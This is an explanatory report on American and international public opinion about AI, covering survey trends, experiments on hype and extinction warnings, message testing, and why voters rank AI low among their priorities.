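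Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm employment (57 and 58 percent) and privacy (69 and 68 percent). Even people who find AI useful every day could therefore agree with a warning about lost jobs. Young adults, for example, use AI more than people over 65 do, but they were more likely to expect its overall impact to be negative (47 percent compared with 30 percent).

People can worry about AI without having a high opinion of what it can do. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 how AI compared with people at tasks such as driving and giving medical advice. In both years they rated AI worse at every task, although fewer did so in 2026. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person, rather than better. Many people are somewhat sceptical of AI's abilities and also believe it is harmful, which is consistent if they fear that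 employers will use it anyway.

People also distinguish between uses of AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16 percent a negative one. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49 to 61 percent between the spring and the summer, but expectations of AI's effect on the country did not change significantly. A survey that asks only about AI in general can therefore miss a large change in opinion about local data centres.

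### Democrats and Republicans

Pew's overall figure for concern about AI has stayed level, but the balance between the parties has shifted, as it has between age groups. The share of Democrats more concerned than excited rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the two parties were by then about equal. In the June 2026 survey, which Pew analysed by party that September, the shares were 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans, according to Roser.

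Control of the White House may partly explain why Democrats have become more concerned about AI. After Donald Trump, a Republican, returned to office in January 2025, Democrats became more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, which Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes as a reversal. But Democrats' concern had already risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, so distrust of Trump cannot explain the whole increase.

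Democrats and Republicans differ more on some questions about AI than on others. Quinnipiac University found that 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, but 49 percent of Democrats and only 28 percent of Republicans were very concerned. ABC News reported that 63 percent of Democrats called AI bad for society, while 51 percent of Republicans called it good.

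The Annenberg Public Policy Center described AI as less polarised than other issues. It asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have handled eight policy areas better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it is still large. The Center's summer survey provides better evidence of common ground because it asked about regulation directly. In that survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little.

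### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. Ipsos asks people in 32 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and whether they find them exciting. On average, 50 percent were nervous in 2026. In Britain, 62 percent were nervous and 29 percent excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) groups the United States with Britain, Canada and Australia as more nervous and less excited than most other countries. Americans were also the most likely of all to think that AI would make their country's economy worse.

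Ipsos usually runs its global surveys on online panels, which in poorer countries tend to reach people who are more urban and educated than the rest of the population. Some of the enthusiasm it finds there may therefore come from the people most likely to benefit from AI. But Pew, in a survey of 37 countries, also found that concern was especially widespread in the richer ones (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*).

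Wealth alone doesn't make a country worried about AI. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew asked people in 25 countries the same question it asks Americans. The United States was among the most concerned, while South Korea, also a rich country with a large technology industry, was the least, at 16 percent. Americans are not enthusiastic even though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are based in their country and advertise there during the Super Bowl. They might be gloomier without that promotion, but a comparison of countries can't settle this, because countries also differ in many other ways, including how secure people feel in their jobs and how much they trust their governments.

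## Do hype and warnings change what people think?

Americans became much more worried about AI in the first half of 2023, while coverage of it was multiplying, but polls can't show whether the coverage caused the worry. Experiments can get closer to an answer by randomly assigning people to read different things and then asking them all the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference in their answers too large to be luck must come from the reading.

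Survey experiments are fairly rare in research on attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviews 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025, of which about one in eight used a survey experiment and nearly 60 percent used ordinary surveys. The experiments relevant to hype and warnings suggest that reading about AI changes people's opinions immediately, but usually only slightly.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

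Some critics argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 3,000 people in May, half British and half American, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

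Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. One group read five items about catastrophic risks, another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, or how significant they would be if they happened. If reading about catastrophic risks distracts people from immediate harms, the first group should give those harms lower ratings than the control group does.

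The table shows how far the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

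The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. The average rating rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, as it would if 28 people in 100 moved up one point and the rest stayed where they were. Ratings of immediate harms mostly rose slightly or did not clearly change.

Only one result supports the critics, the fall of 0.42 in May. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. That many tests would probably produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted their figures, and the fall then just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They ran the June experiment partly to check the earlier results, and the rating did not fall. The June result deserves more weight because more people took part and each of them rated every statement instead of one picked at random.

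The same caution applies to the small rises in concern about immediate harms, since only the one in February survived the adjustment. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, welcomes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The experiments give good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't reduce other worries about AI, but only weak evidence for the claim in the commentary's title that it adds to them.

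In every group in the June experiment, people thought a catastrophe was less likely than immediate harms. Gilardi concluded that people are "much more worried" about present risks, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. However, participants said that a catastrophe, if it happened, would be about as significant as the immediate harms or the benefits, which is strange if they took the question literally. Some may have given everything a high number, or found the catastrophe too remote to picture. Comparing groups is more reliable than comparing dangers, because a habit of giving high numbers should affect every group equally.

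The experiments also didn't test part of the critics' argument. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether extinction stories make readers less concerned about other harms, but not whether the stories take up space, money or lawmakers' time. A reader can rate both dangers highly, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has less room there for a story about biased software, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Measuring those effects would require studying newsrooms, funders and parliaments. Hoes was careful in the university's statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

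### Promises and warnings

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) compared the effects of a promise and a warning about AI. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that, according to some, AI "can make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second group read instead that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third read both sentences in random order, and a fourth read neither. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged all three into a support score from 0 to 4.

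Support averaged 2.50 among people who read neither sentence, 2.59 among those who read the promise and 2.41 among those who read the warning. Only the gap of 0.18 between the promise and the warning was too large to put down to chance. The warning, which mentioned the end of humanity, had no clear effect compared with reading neither sentence.

Pictures made a difference only in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when people saw the promise with images of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when they saw the warning with images of murderous AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. News organisations often illustrate stories about AI with pictures like these. Putting a film robot above a sober warning may strengthen the warning's effect. It may also make the danger look like fiction, but the survey included no question about that.

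Longer texts can change opinions more. In an American experiment in May 2024 with about 3,000 people, some read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about how AI would improve health care, education, work and public safety. They rated AI's future effects 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who read only a definition. A matching article about the risks in the same areas lowered the rating by 0.8 points. The researchers excluded anyone in any group who failed an attention check. In the article groups, they also excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The people left in those groups may therefore have been slightly more attentive, which could have made the effects look larger.

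The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation of AI by about 0.2 points. The enthusiastic article made people more hopeful about AI but did not reduce their support for regulation. If real hype works the same way, it could win customers without turning them against regulation.

Results may depend on the subject, however. Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa and his co-authors tested messages about AI and energy use in an online experiment. Positive messages made people keener on AI-enabled appliances and on government subsidies for such technology. Negative messages made them less keen on the subsidies and more supportive of regulation. It made very little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. That may not apply to speakers with a more obvious stake, such as an executive selling the product or a campaigner trying to stop it.

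The enthusiastic texts in these experiments were also milder than much real promotion. Researchers designed them to be a fair match for the warning, so they didn't include a product launch, a celebrity or a free chatbot to try. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a holiday gets a demonstration as well as a message. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how much companies can change people's views, although a demonstration can also disappoint.

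### Hearing both sides

Outside a survey, few people hear only promises or only warnings. When Bingaman and colleagues showed people both sentences, support averaged 2.55, close to the average for people who read neither. This average also did not differ clearly from the averages for people who read only the promise or only the warning. The two messages may have cancelled each other out, but their separate effects were so small that the experiment was a poor test of this.

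For a thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev gave students an article that presented AI both as social progress and as a Pandora's box of dangers. The students who read it reported stronger positive emotions, but the article had no other detectable effect on their feelings about AI or their opinions of it. Obozintsev suggests that acknowledging popular fears may be a good way to promote positive feelings about AI. If so, a company might make people like its product more by mentioning the dangers. One experiment on students is weak evidence for this, particularly since the article did not detectably change their opinions.

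In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) also included competing messages. They surveyed 1,035 Americans and showed them tweets about image generators. Some tweets treated the images as real art, others expressed artists' concerns or outrage, and one version of the survey offered competing interpretations. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites the experiment as evidence that such framing can significantly influence attitudes.

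In the same survey, people who followed technology news were more supportive of AI art but also more likely to believe that image generators would take jobs. They may have absorbed both the enthusiasm and the warning from what they read. But Brewer and colleagues did not assign people to read technology news, so those readers may have started out more interested in AI and better informed about it.

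A more realistic test would pair a company's launch announcement with a warning about the same model and vary which came first. It would also ask people how important AI was compared with other issues, since hype might weaken a warning mainly through its effect on salience. Most of these experiments provide little evidence about salience because they measured whether people believed something about AI or supported a policy.

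### ChatGPT in the Dutch news

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can track opinion alongside real news coverage over months, although researchers don't control what participants read. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, looked for signs of a moral panic about ChatGPT in the Netherlands. A moral panic is a period of intense, mostly hostile public discussion in which people come to see a threat as much larger than it is. They collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published by Dutch newspapers and news sites between January and October 2023. They compared these with a four-round survey over the same months, in which 1,212 people answered the first round and 750 answered the last.

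To estimate how much each person had read about ChatGPT, they used the following formula:

exposure = ln Σ (days per week the person uses an outlet × articles about ChatGPT in that outlet)

The sum covers all the outlets and includes articles from the four weeks before each round. Suppose someone reads a newspaper five days a week and a news site two days a week, and the newspaper has run 20 articles about ChatGPT and the site 30. The sum is 5 × 20 + 2 × 30 = 160, and its natural logarithm is about 5.1. Taking the logarithm stops a few very heavy readers from dominating the results. To measure exposure to good or bad publicity, Dubèl and colleagues also multiplied each outlet's figure by the tone of its sentences about ChatGPT, as rated by software.

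News coverage seems to have made more people aware of ChatGPT. The share who had heard of it rose from 56 percent in January and February to 88 percent in September and October. Among people who had not heard of it before a given round, the statistical model predicts that 54 percent of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above the average) would have heard of it by that round, compared with 45 percent of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). The model adjusts for age, education, social media use and several other characteristics.

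The tone of the coverage had no detectable influence on what people thought. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average answer was 3.6 both at the beginning of the year and in the autumn. It dipped to 3.3 in March and April, around the time of the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. The letter may have contributed, but only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered this question, so the average could also have dipped because those who had just heard of it were more sceptical.

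Dubèl and colleagues found no moral panic in the newspapers either. The overall tone towards ChatGPT stayed level, and the share of negative sentences fell. Ryazanov and colleagues found much more talk of danger on popular English-language sites after ChatGPT's launch than before it, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the Dutch articles were all published after the launch.

These results resemble Cohen's description of a press that influences what people think about but not what they think. The evidence that news doesn't change what people think is weak, though. An outlet's tone can hardly explain changes in opinion if the tone barely changes. Dubèl and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test whether news drives a panic, because there was no panic to study. They estimated exposure from the reading habits people reported at the start, without knowing which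 articles anyone had opened, and errors of this kind tend to hide real effects. In an earlier American panel survey, Brewer found that use of technology news predicted changes in support for AI.

### Which warning would make people act?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared 18 short warnings about AI to find out which would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

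They used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly drawn messages, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. A message gets a positive score if people pick it as the most compelling more often than the least, and a negative score if the reverse is true. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where people may call every message important.

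Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, although they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with older people and Trump voters, so people don't reject every message about mass death.

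Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their test can't establish that, because it measured only which of the 18 messages people preferred. One theme would have come last even if every message had persuaded people to write to their representatives. The test also had no control group and didn't count petitions or letters. The results do suggest that a campaign with room for only one short message would do better to focus on jobs.

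Staff at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations wrote the paper. Its stated aim is to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation, and its advice favours the kind of campaign that the Seismic Foundation's research on receptive audiences would support. That is a reason to look closely at the conclusions. But the people who wrote the paper also take the possibility of extinction seriously, so they had no wish to discredit the idea.

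They offer three explanations for why messages about extinction did poorly. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. All three are plausible, but the message test did not compare them. A simpler possibility is that people consider extinction less likely than more immediate harms, as participants in Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment did.

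Messages about jobs are popular, but they may not lead to political action either. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about work but rarely connected a threat to their own jobs with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they might find a message about jobs the most compelling and respond by taking a course rather than writing to a representative.

### An evening at Harvard

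Trippenbach and colleagues use "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message so stark that most people will probably dismiss it. The phrase is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California that warns of extinction from AI. On 11 March 2026 Soares presented the book's argument to about 180 people at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took questions from the audience.

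In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and 89 completed both surveys. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range.

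The jump in the median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. The median rose by a whole range because a few people crossed a boundary, while the average estimate rose only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

The effect depended heavily on how much people already knew about the argument.

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
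|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table leaves out one person who had never heard the argument.) This pattern makes sense because newcomers had the most to learn, but the top row represents only nine people who revised their views upwards, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

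The audience was also self-selected. People who go out on a weekday evening to hear about a book with that title are unusually interested in the subject, and probably unusually worried too. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 poll of American voters, 70 percent agreed with the same statement, and in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 percent did. Agreement in the audience had almost no room to rise and was 96 percent after the event, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

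The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people may have felt some pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If none of them changed their estimates, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would be about four points instead of six. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and he has an obvious interest in showing that the argument persuades people.

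Even so, the results are a useful check on the message test. An hour of argument, with objections and answers, appears to have moved some people who knew little about the subject, and hardly anyone in that group moved the other way. The extinction messages that ranked last in the message test were only about a line long. Campaigners may therefore do badly with extinction as a slogan but better when they explain the risk to people willing to listen, although most of the public will never attend such an event.

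### Five minutes of reading and years of news

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Bingaman and colleagues measured opinions immediately after people read a few lines. Kestin and Soares asked their questions at the end of the evening. None of them checked weeks later whether people still held the new opinion, so their results don't show how long the change lasts. Bingaman and colleagues recommend testing how long such effects last and how repeated exposure affects people.

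The effect of repeated coverage depends heavily on how long each article's influence lasts. Suppose that a reader sees one enthusiastic article about AI every week, and that each makes them 0.2 points more favourable to AI on a seven-point scale. If half of each article's effect wears off every week, the total levels off at 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 and so on, or 0.4 points. If half takes ten weeks to wear off, the total eventually reaches about 3 points, a very large shift. A survey taken five minutes after the first article would find the same 0.2-point effect in both cases.

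The real total would probably be smaller than 3, because the fiftieth article on a subject is unlikely to move anyone as much as the first. By 2024, people in a control group, who read no headlines in the experiment, had also lived through more than a year of news about ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of adding five headlines to that coverage. If the earlier coverage had already had most of its effect, the added effect would be small even if the news as a whole had changed opinion a great deal.

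In other respects, experiments may exaggerate the influence of the news. Participants have to look at the text, while a reader at home can scroll past it or never see it. They also answer before talking over what they read with friends and family, and such discussion is one of the steps in Kasperson and colleagues' account of how alarm spreads.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, has tried to include conversation in its research. For *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its researchers tested ways of describing AI in a survey experiment, then tried the promising ones in six group discussions with 36 people in total. In the experiment, two of the definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns and made them less inclined to think of it as conscious. But only 21 percent of participants said their understanding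 of AI had changed. The discussions can show whether an idea survives when people talk it over, but the groups were too small to show how often that would happen in the population.

Researchers could learn much more by paying a random half of a large panel to follow a particular news source for several months, then questioning the whole panel again after the payments stopped. One group might get a newsletter that reports company launches enthusiastically, another a newsletter about AI's dangers, and a third both. The study would be expensive, but it would test how repeated exposure and competing messages affect opinion, and whether the effects last.

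Without evidence of this kind, the flat trend in Pew's surveys since 2023 is hard to interpret. Hype and warnings may both have had little effect on people who had already made up their minds. Or they may have changed many people's opinions in opposite directions, leaving the national average level.

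## Why can people who warn about AI feel unheard when most of the public shares their concern?

Most of those experiments measured whether people believed a message about AI, but someone can believe a warning and still give it little thought. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American online magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list.

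About 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI among their top two issues. That is roughly 7 percent of those who thought extinction likely. Another 4 percent of voters ranked AI that highly but didn't call extinction likely, or about 5 percent of the 73 percent who didn't. These shares are rough because of rounding, but voters who thought AI would probably end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. Most of those who ranked it highly may have been thinking of something else, such as jobs or data centres.

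These figures are too weak to show that voters don't care. Voters could name only two issues, so AI would have scored zero even if every one of them had ranked it third. "Likely" can also mean likely some day. A nurse who thinks AI will probably destroy humanity in the end may still name her rent and her father's care, because she wants somebody to deal with those this year. And some of the 27 percent may never have thought about the question before a pollster asked it.

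Later polls also found that few people put AI first. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned the advance of computers or technology between May and July 2026, and 1 percent did so between August and October. By comparison, 26 percent named the government and 17 percent the cost of living. In July, Pew asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss. The economy came first with 29 percent, and AI didn't reach the 4 percent needed to appear on the list (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Days before the November election, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

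These questions probably understate how much AI matters to people, since someone who fears that a chatbot will take her job may answer "unemployment". Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but they seemed to see it as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable.

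How much concern a survey finds also depends on the type of question. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that Americans rated every AI policy problem they were shown as highly important. Such ratings don't require people to put one problem below another, as a ranking would.

Congressional staff have noticed that voters rank AI low. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a Punchbowl News survey of senior staffers in spring 2026, found that 93 percent put the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 6 percent included AI or data centres. A researcher who briefs Congress on the risk of extinction from AI may therefore meet staffers who accept the argument but expect no voter to ask about it.

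### Why belief doesn't become a priority

Everyday problems are the best-documented competition AI faces for public attention, because polls show people filling their short lists of concerns with prices and healthcare. The pattern extends beyond the United States. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries and areas, found that daily experience shapes what people name as their country's most pressing problem more than external indicators alone do. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger from AI stays "theoretical" until people see its effects in their own lives.

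People who warn about AI may feel unheard partly because most people don't worry about it much in daily life. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults online in April 2023 and weighted the results to match the population. It found that 72 percent worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives. Worry was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting it to cause extinction within 50 years. This may be because lost jobs are easier to imagine than extinction. But the question about harm and good could also cover every kind of damage, which would make it a better predictor of worry regardless of what people found easy to imagine.

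People can see even a threat to jobs as somebody else's problem, as many did in Quinnipiac University's survey. Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?* found the same pattern in Pew data, where nearly three in four workers were concerned for workers generally but only one in three were concerned for themselves.

Jain expects public opinion to move quickly if the harm becomes real. He compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but they gave little sign of how badly Republicans would suffer once the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. The comparison gives his view some support, but the ruling changed the law overnight, and AI's harms may arrive too gradually to produce a similar reaction. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI a priority.

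Many people who accept that AI could cause extinction evidently think it is decades away. In Rethink Priorities' poll, 9 percent of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. In a YouGov poll from about the same time, which used different wording and set no deadline, 44 percent called extinction very or somewhat likely. Nobody seems to have checked whether the expected delay is why people rank AI low among their priorities. A pollster could ask people when they expect the danger and compare the priorities of those who say ten years with those of people who say fifty.

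People may also think the danger is further away than it is because they underestimate exponential growth. Someone who sees a quantity double in a year, and expects the same absolute gain every year, will predict that it will reach 11 times its original size after ten years. If it kept doubling, it would reach 1,024 times its original size. Psychologists have found this bias even in highly educated people who know about it, but the research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite concerns growth in general, not AI forecasts.

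The claim that people avoid thinking about AI because they avoid thinking about death is mostly conjecture. It draws on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death cause anxiety, which people defend against by clinging to their existing beliefs and by playing down or rejecting the message. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments on this in other settings, including advertising.

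Their examples fit the theory badly. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with making the public take the issue more seriously, even though it shows mass death. They explain this exception by saying that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, but in that case the public's reaction depends on whether a danger feels familiar, not on whether it involves death. They also report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the warnings of 2023, while in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots, searches for "AI regulation" rose from almost nothing. The audience at Harvard didn't react defensively either. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates of the risk also tended to become more confident in them, although that audience had chosen to come.

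Chatbots' usefulness hasn't stopped people from worrying about AI. According to Gallup, people who use AI frequently at work say they spend less time searching and writing, but they are also twice as likely as other workers to fear losing their jobs to it. That comparison can't separate the effect of using AI from that of having the kind of job AI can do. Usefulness may still weaken support for restrictions, since people in Rethink Priorities' poll who expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause in AI research.

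Pollsters have also measured how powerless people feel about AI, but not the consequences of that feeling. In a 2019 British survey, a large majority felt unable to influence how AI develops. Americans now have little reason to think voting will help, because 51 percent told Pew in July 2026 that they agreed with neither party on AI. That was the highest share for any of the twelve issues in the poll, followed by 33 percent for the budget deficit. A voter who is terrified of AI but sees no difference between the parties on it has good reason to vote based on other issues.

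*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a campaigner's post on LessWrong, argues that extinction makes people feel especially powerless because stories that move people to act need someone to rescue, and extinction leaves no survivors. It contrasts the largest AI safety protest with local data centre meetings, some of which drew so many people that they had to move outdoors. The contrast fits this argument, but the meetings could equally have drawn crowds because data centres are nearby and residents can ask a council to reject them.

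### Concern about what?

The public only loosely shares the concern of people who warn about AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed its surveys on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Pew found that 57 percent of American adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, and it asked that group to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, given by 27 percent, was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships. Inaccurate information was mentioned by 18 percent, loss of control by 17 percent, misuse by 11 percent and job losses by 9 percent.

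Just under 10 percent of American adults brought up loss of control unprompted (17 percent of 57 percent). Far more say they are worried about it when a pollster suggests it. A teacher who told Pew that children were losing their curiosity might agree that AI is dangerous but have no interest in a treaty on superintelligence. When Rethink Priorities asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 42 percent chose nuclear war and 4 percent chose AI.

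It is unclear whether fear of losing control of AI has fallen. According to the LessWrong post, the Seismic Foundation found that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, cite its survey among polls showing that the fear held steady at around 60 percent. Both findings can be right only if they come from different questions.

### What people think other people think

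Pluralistic ignorance is a shared misperception of what other people think or do. To measure it, researchers ask people for their own view and for their guess at how many others hold it, then compare the average guess with the real share. Suppose 70 people in a town of 100 worry about AI. On average, the worried people guess that 50 do, and the others guess that 30 do. The town's average guess is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 44, which is 26 below the actual number. The worried people still guess higher than the others because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than people who don't. Psychologists call that tendency the false consensus effect, and it can exist alongside pluralistic ignorance.

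The best-known example concerns climate change. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, a study of 6,119 people, found that 66 to 80 percent of Americans supported major climate policies, but 80 to 90 percent underestimated how common that support and concern about climate change were. This mistake can make people less willing to discuss a problem and lead them to take a vocal minority for the majority. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, found that Americans also underestimate how much their fellow citizens care about future generations.

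Even on climate change, people don't always underestimate how many others share their view, so they may not do so on AI either. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* covered 11 countries. In seven, people underestimated how many others believed that humans were the main cause of climate change, by up to 12 percentage points in Brazil. In the other four, they overestimated the number, by up to 17 points in China.

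The one direct test on AI found that people, if anything, overestimated how many Americans saw a serious risk of extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13 percent and the average was 18 percent, while the real figure was 9 percent. But few people held this belief, and there is less room to underestimate a small number. A better test would ask people Pew's question about concern and excitement and then ask them to guess the national result.

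Studies of how people perceive others' use of AI have produced conflicting results. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) found that Americans consistently underestimated how many people used chatbots to write messages, particularly among their own friends and relatives. In *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024), 148 programming students thought their classmates used language models more than the classmates reported. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students at a liberal arts college were nearly right, guessing that 64.5 percent of their peers used AI regularly when 62 percent reported at least occasional use.

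Experts also misjudge one another. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers who study how computers process language, about six months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers gave their views on disputed statements and predicted how many colleagues would agree. A large majority rejected the idea that simply scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, but they thought it was much more popular than it was.

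The survey found that enthusiasm was less common than it seemed. Michael and colleagues point out that researchers learn about each other's opinions from conferences and social media, which amplify people who are already prominent. However, only about 5 percent of eligible researchers answered the survey, so its results may not reflect what the field thought.

### Who keeps quiet

People who misjudge what others think may also stop saying what they think themselves. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann studied West Germany's 1965 election and noticed that people were more willing to state an opinion when they thought it was popular. People who feel outnumbered say less, which makes their opinion seem rarer, so others who share it also fall silent. In the 1970s she called this a "spiral of silence", according to the Free Speech Center's *Self-censorship and the spiral of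 silence*.

*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) tested whether Reddit users stay silent when they think their opinion is in the minority. Counting existing posts would have missed the opinions people held back, so the researchers used language models to suggest controversial topics for each community, then checked with active members that the topics were acceptable to discuss. Of the people who thought they were in the minority, 72.1 percent stayed silent. As a group, they were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority.

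Even a real majority could fall silent in this way. *How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) presents a mathematical model in which people become more or less willing to speak depending on the reactions they get. If a minority sticks together, its members get support whenever they speak, while members of the scattered majority mostly meet objections and learn to keep quiet. AI enthusiasts, who follow one another online and work at the same companies, might be such a minority, but the model shows only that a majority can be silenced like this.

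There is little evidence of a spiral of silence about AI among the public. Rethink Priorities asked people to guess others' views partly because some might hide their own for fear of "appearing unhinged". The guesses were higher than the share who said they expected extinction, which could mean that some people were hiding that belief or that people guessed too high. A spiral of silence also requires people to have an opinion and hold it back, whereas someone who rarely thinks about AI will rarely mention it, even among friends who would agree.

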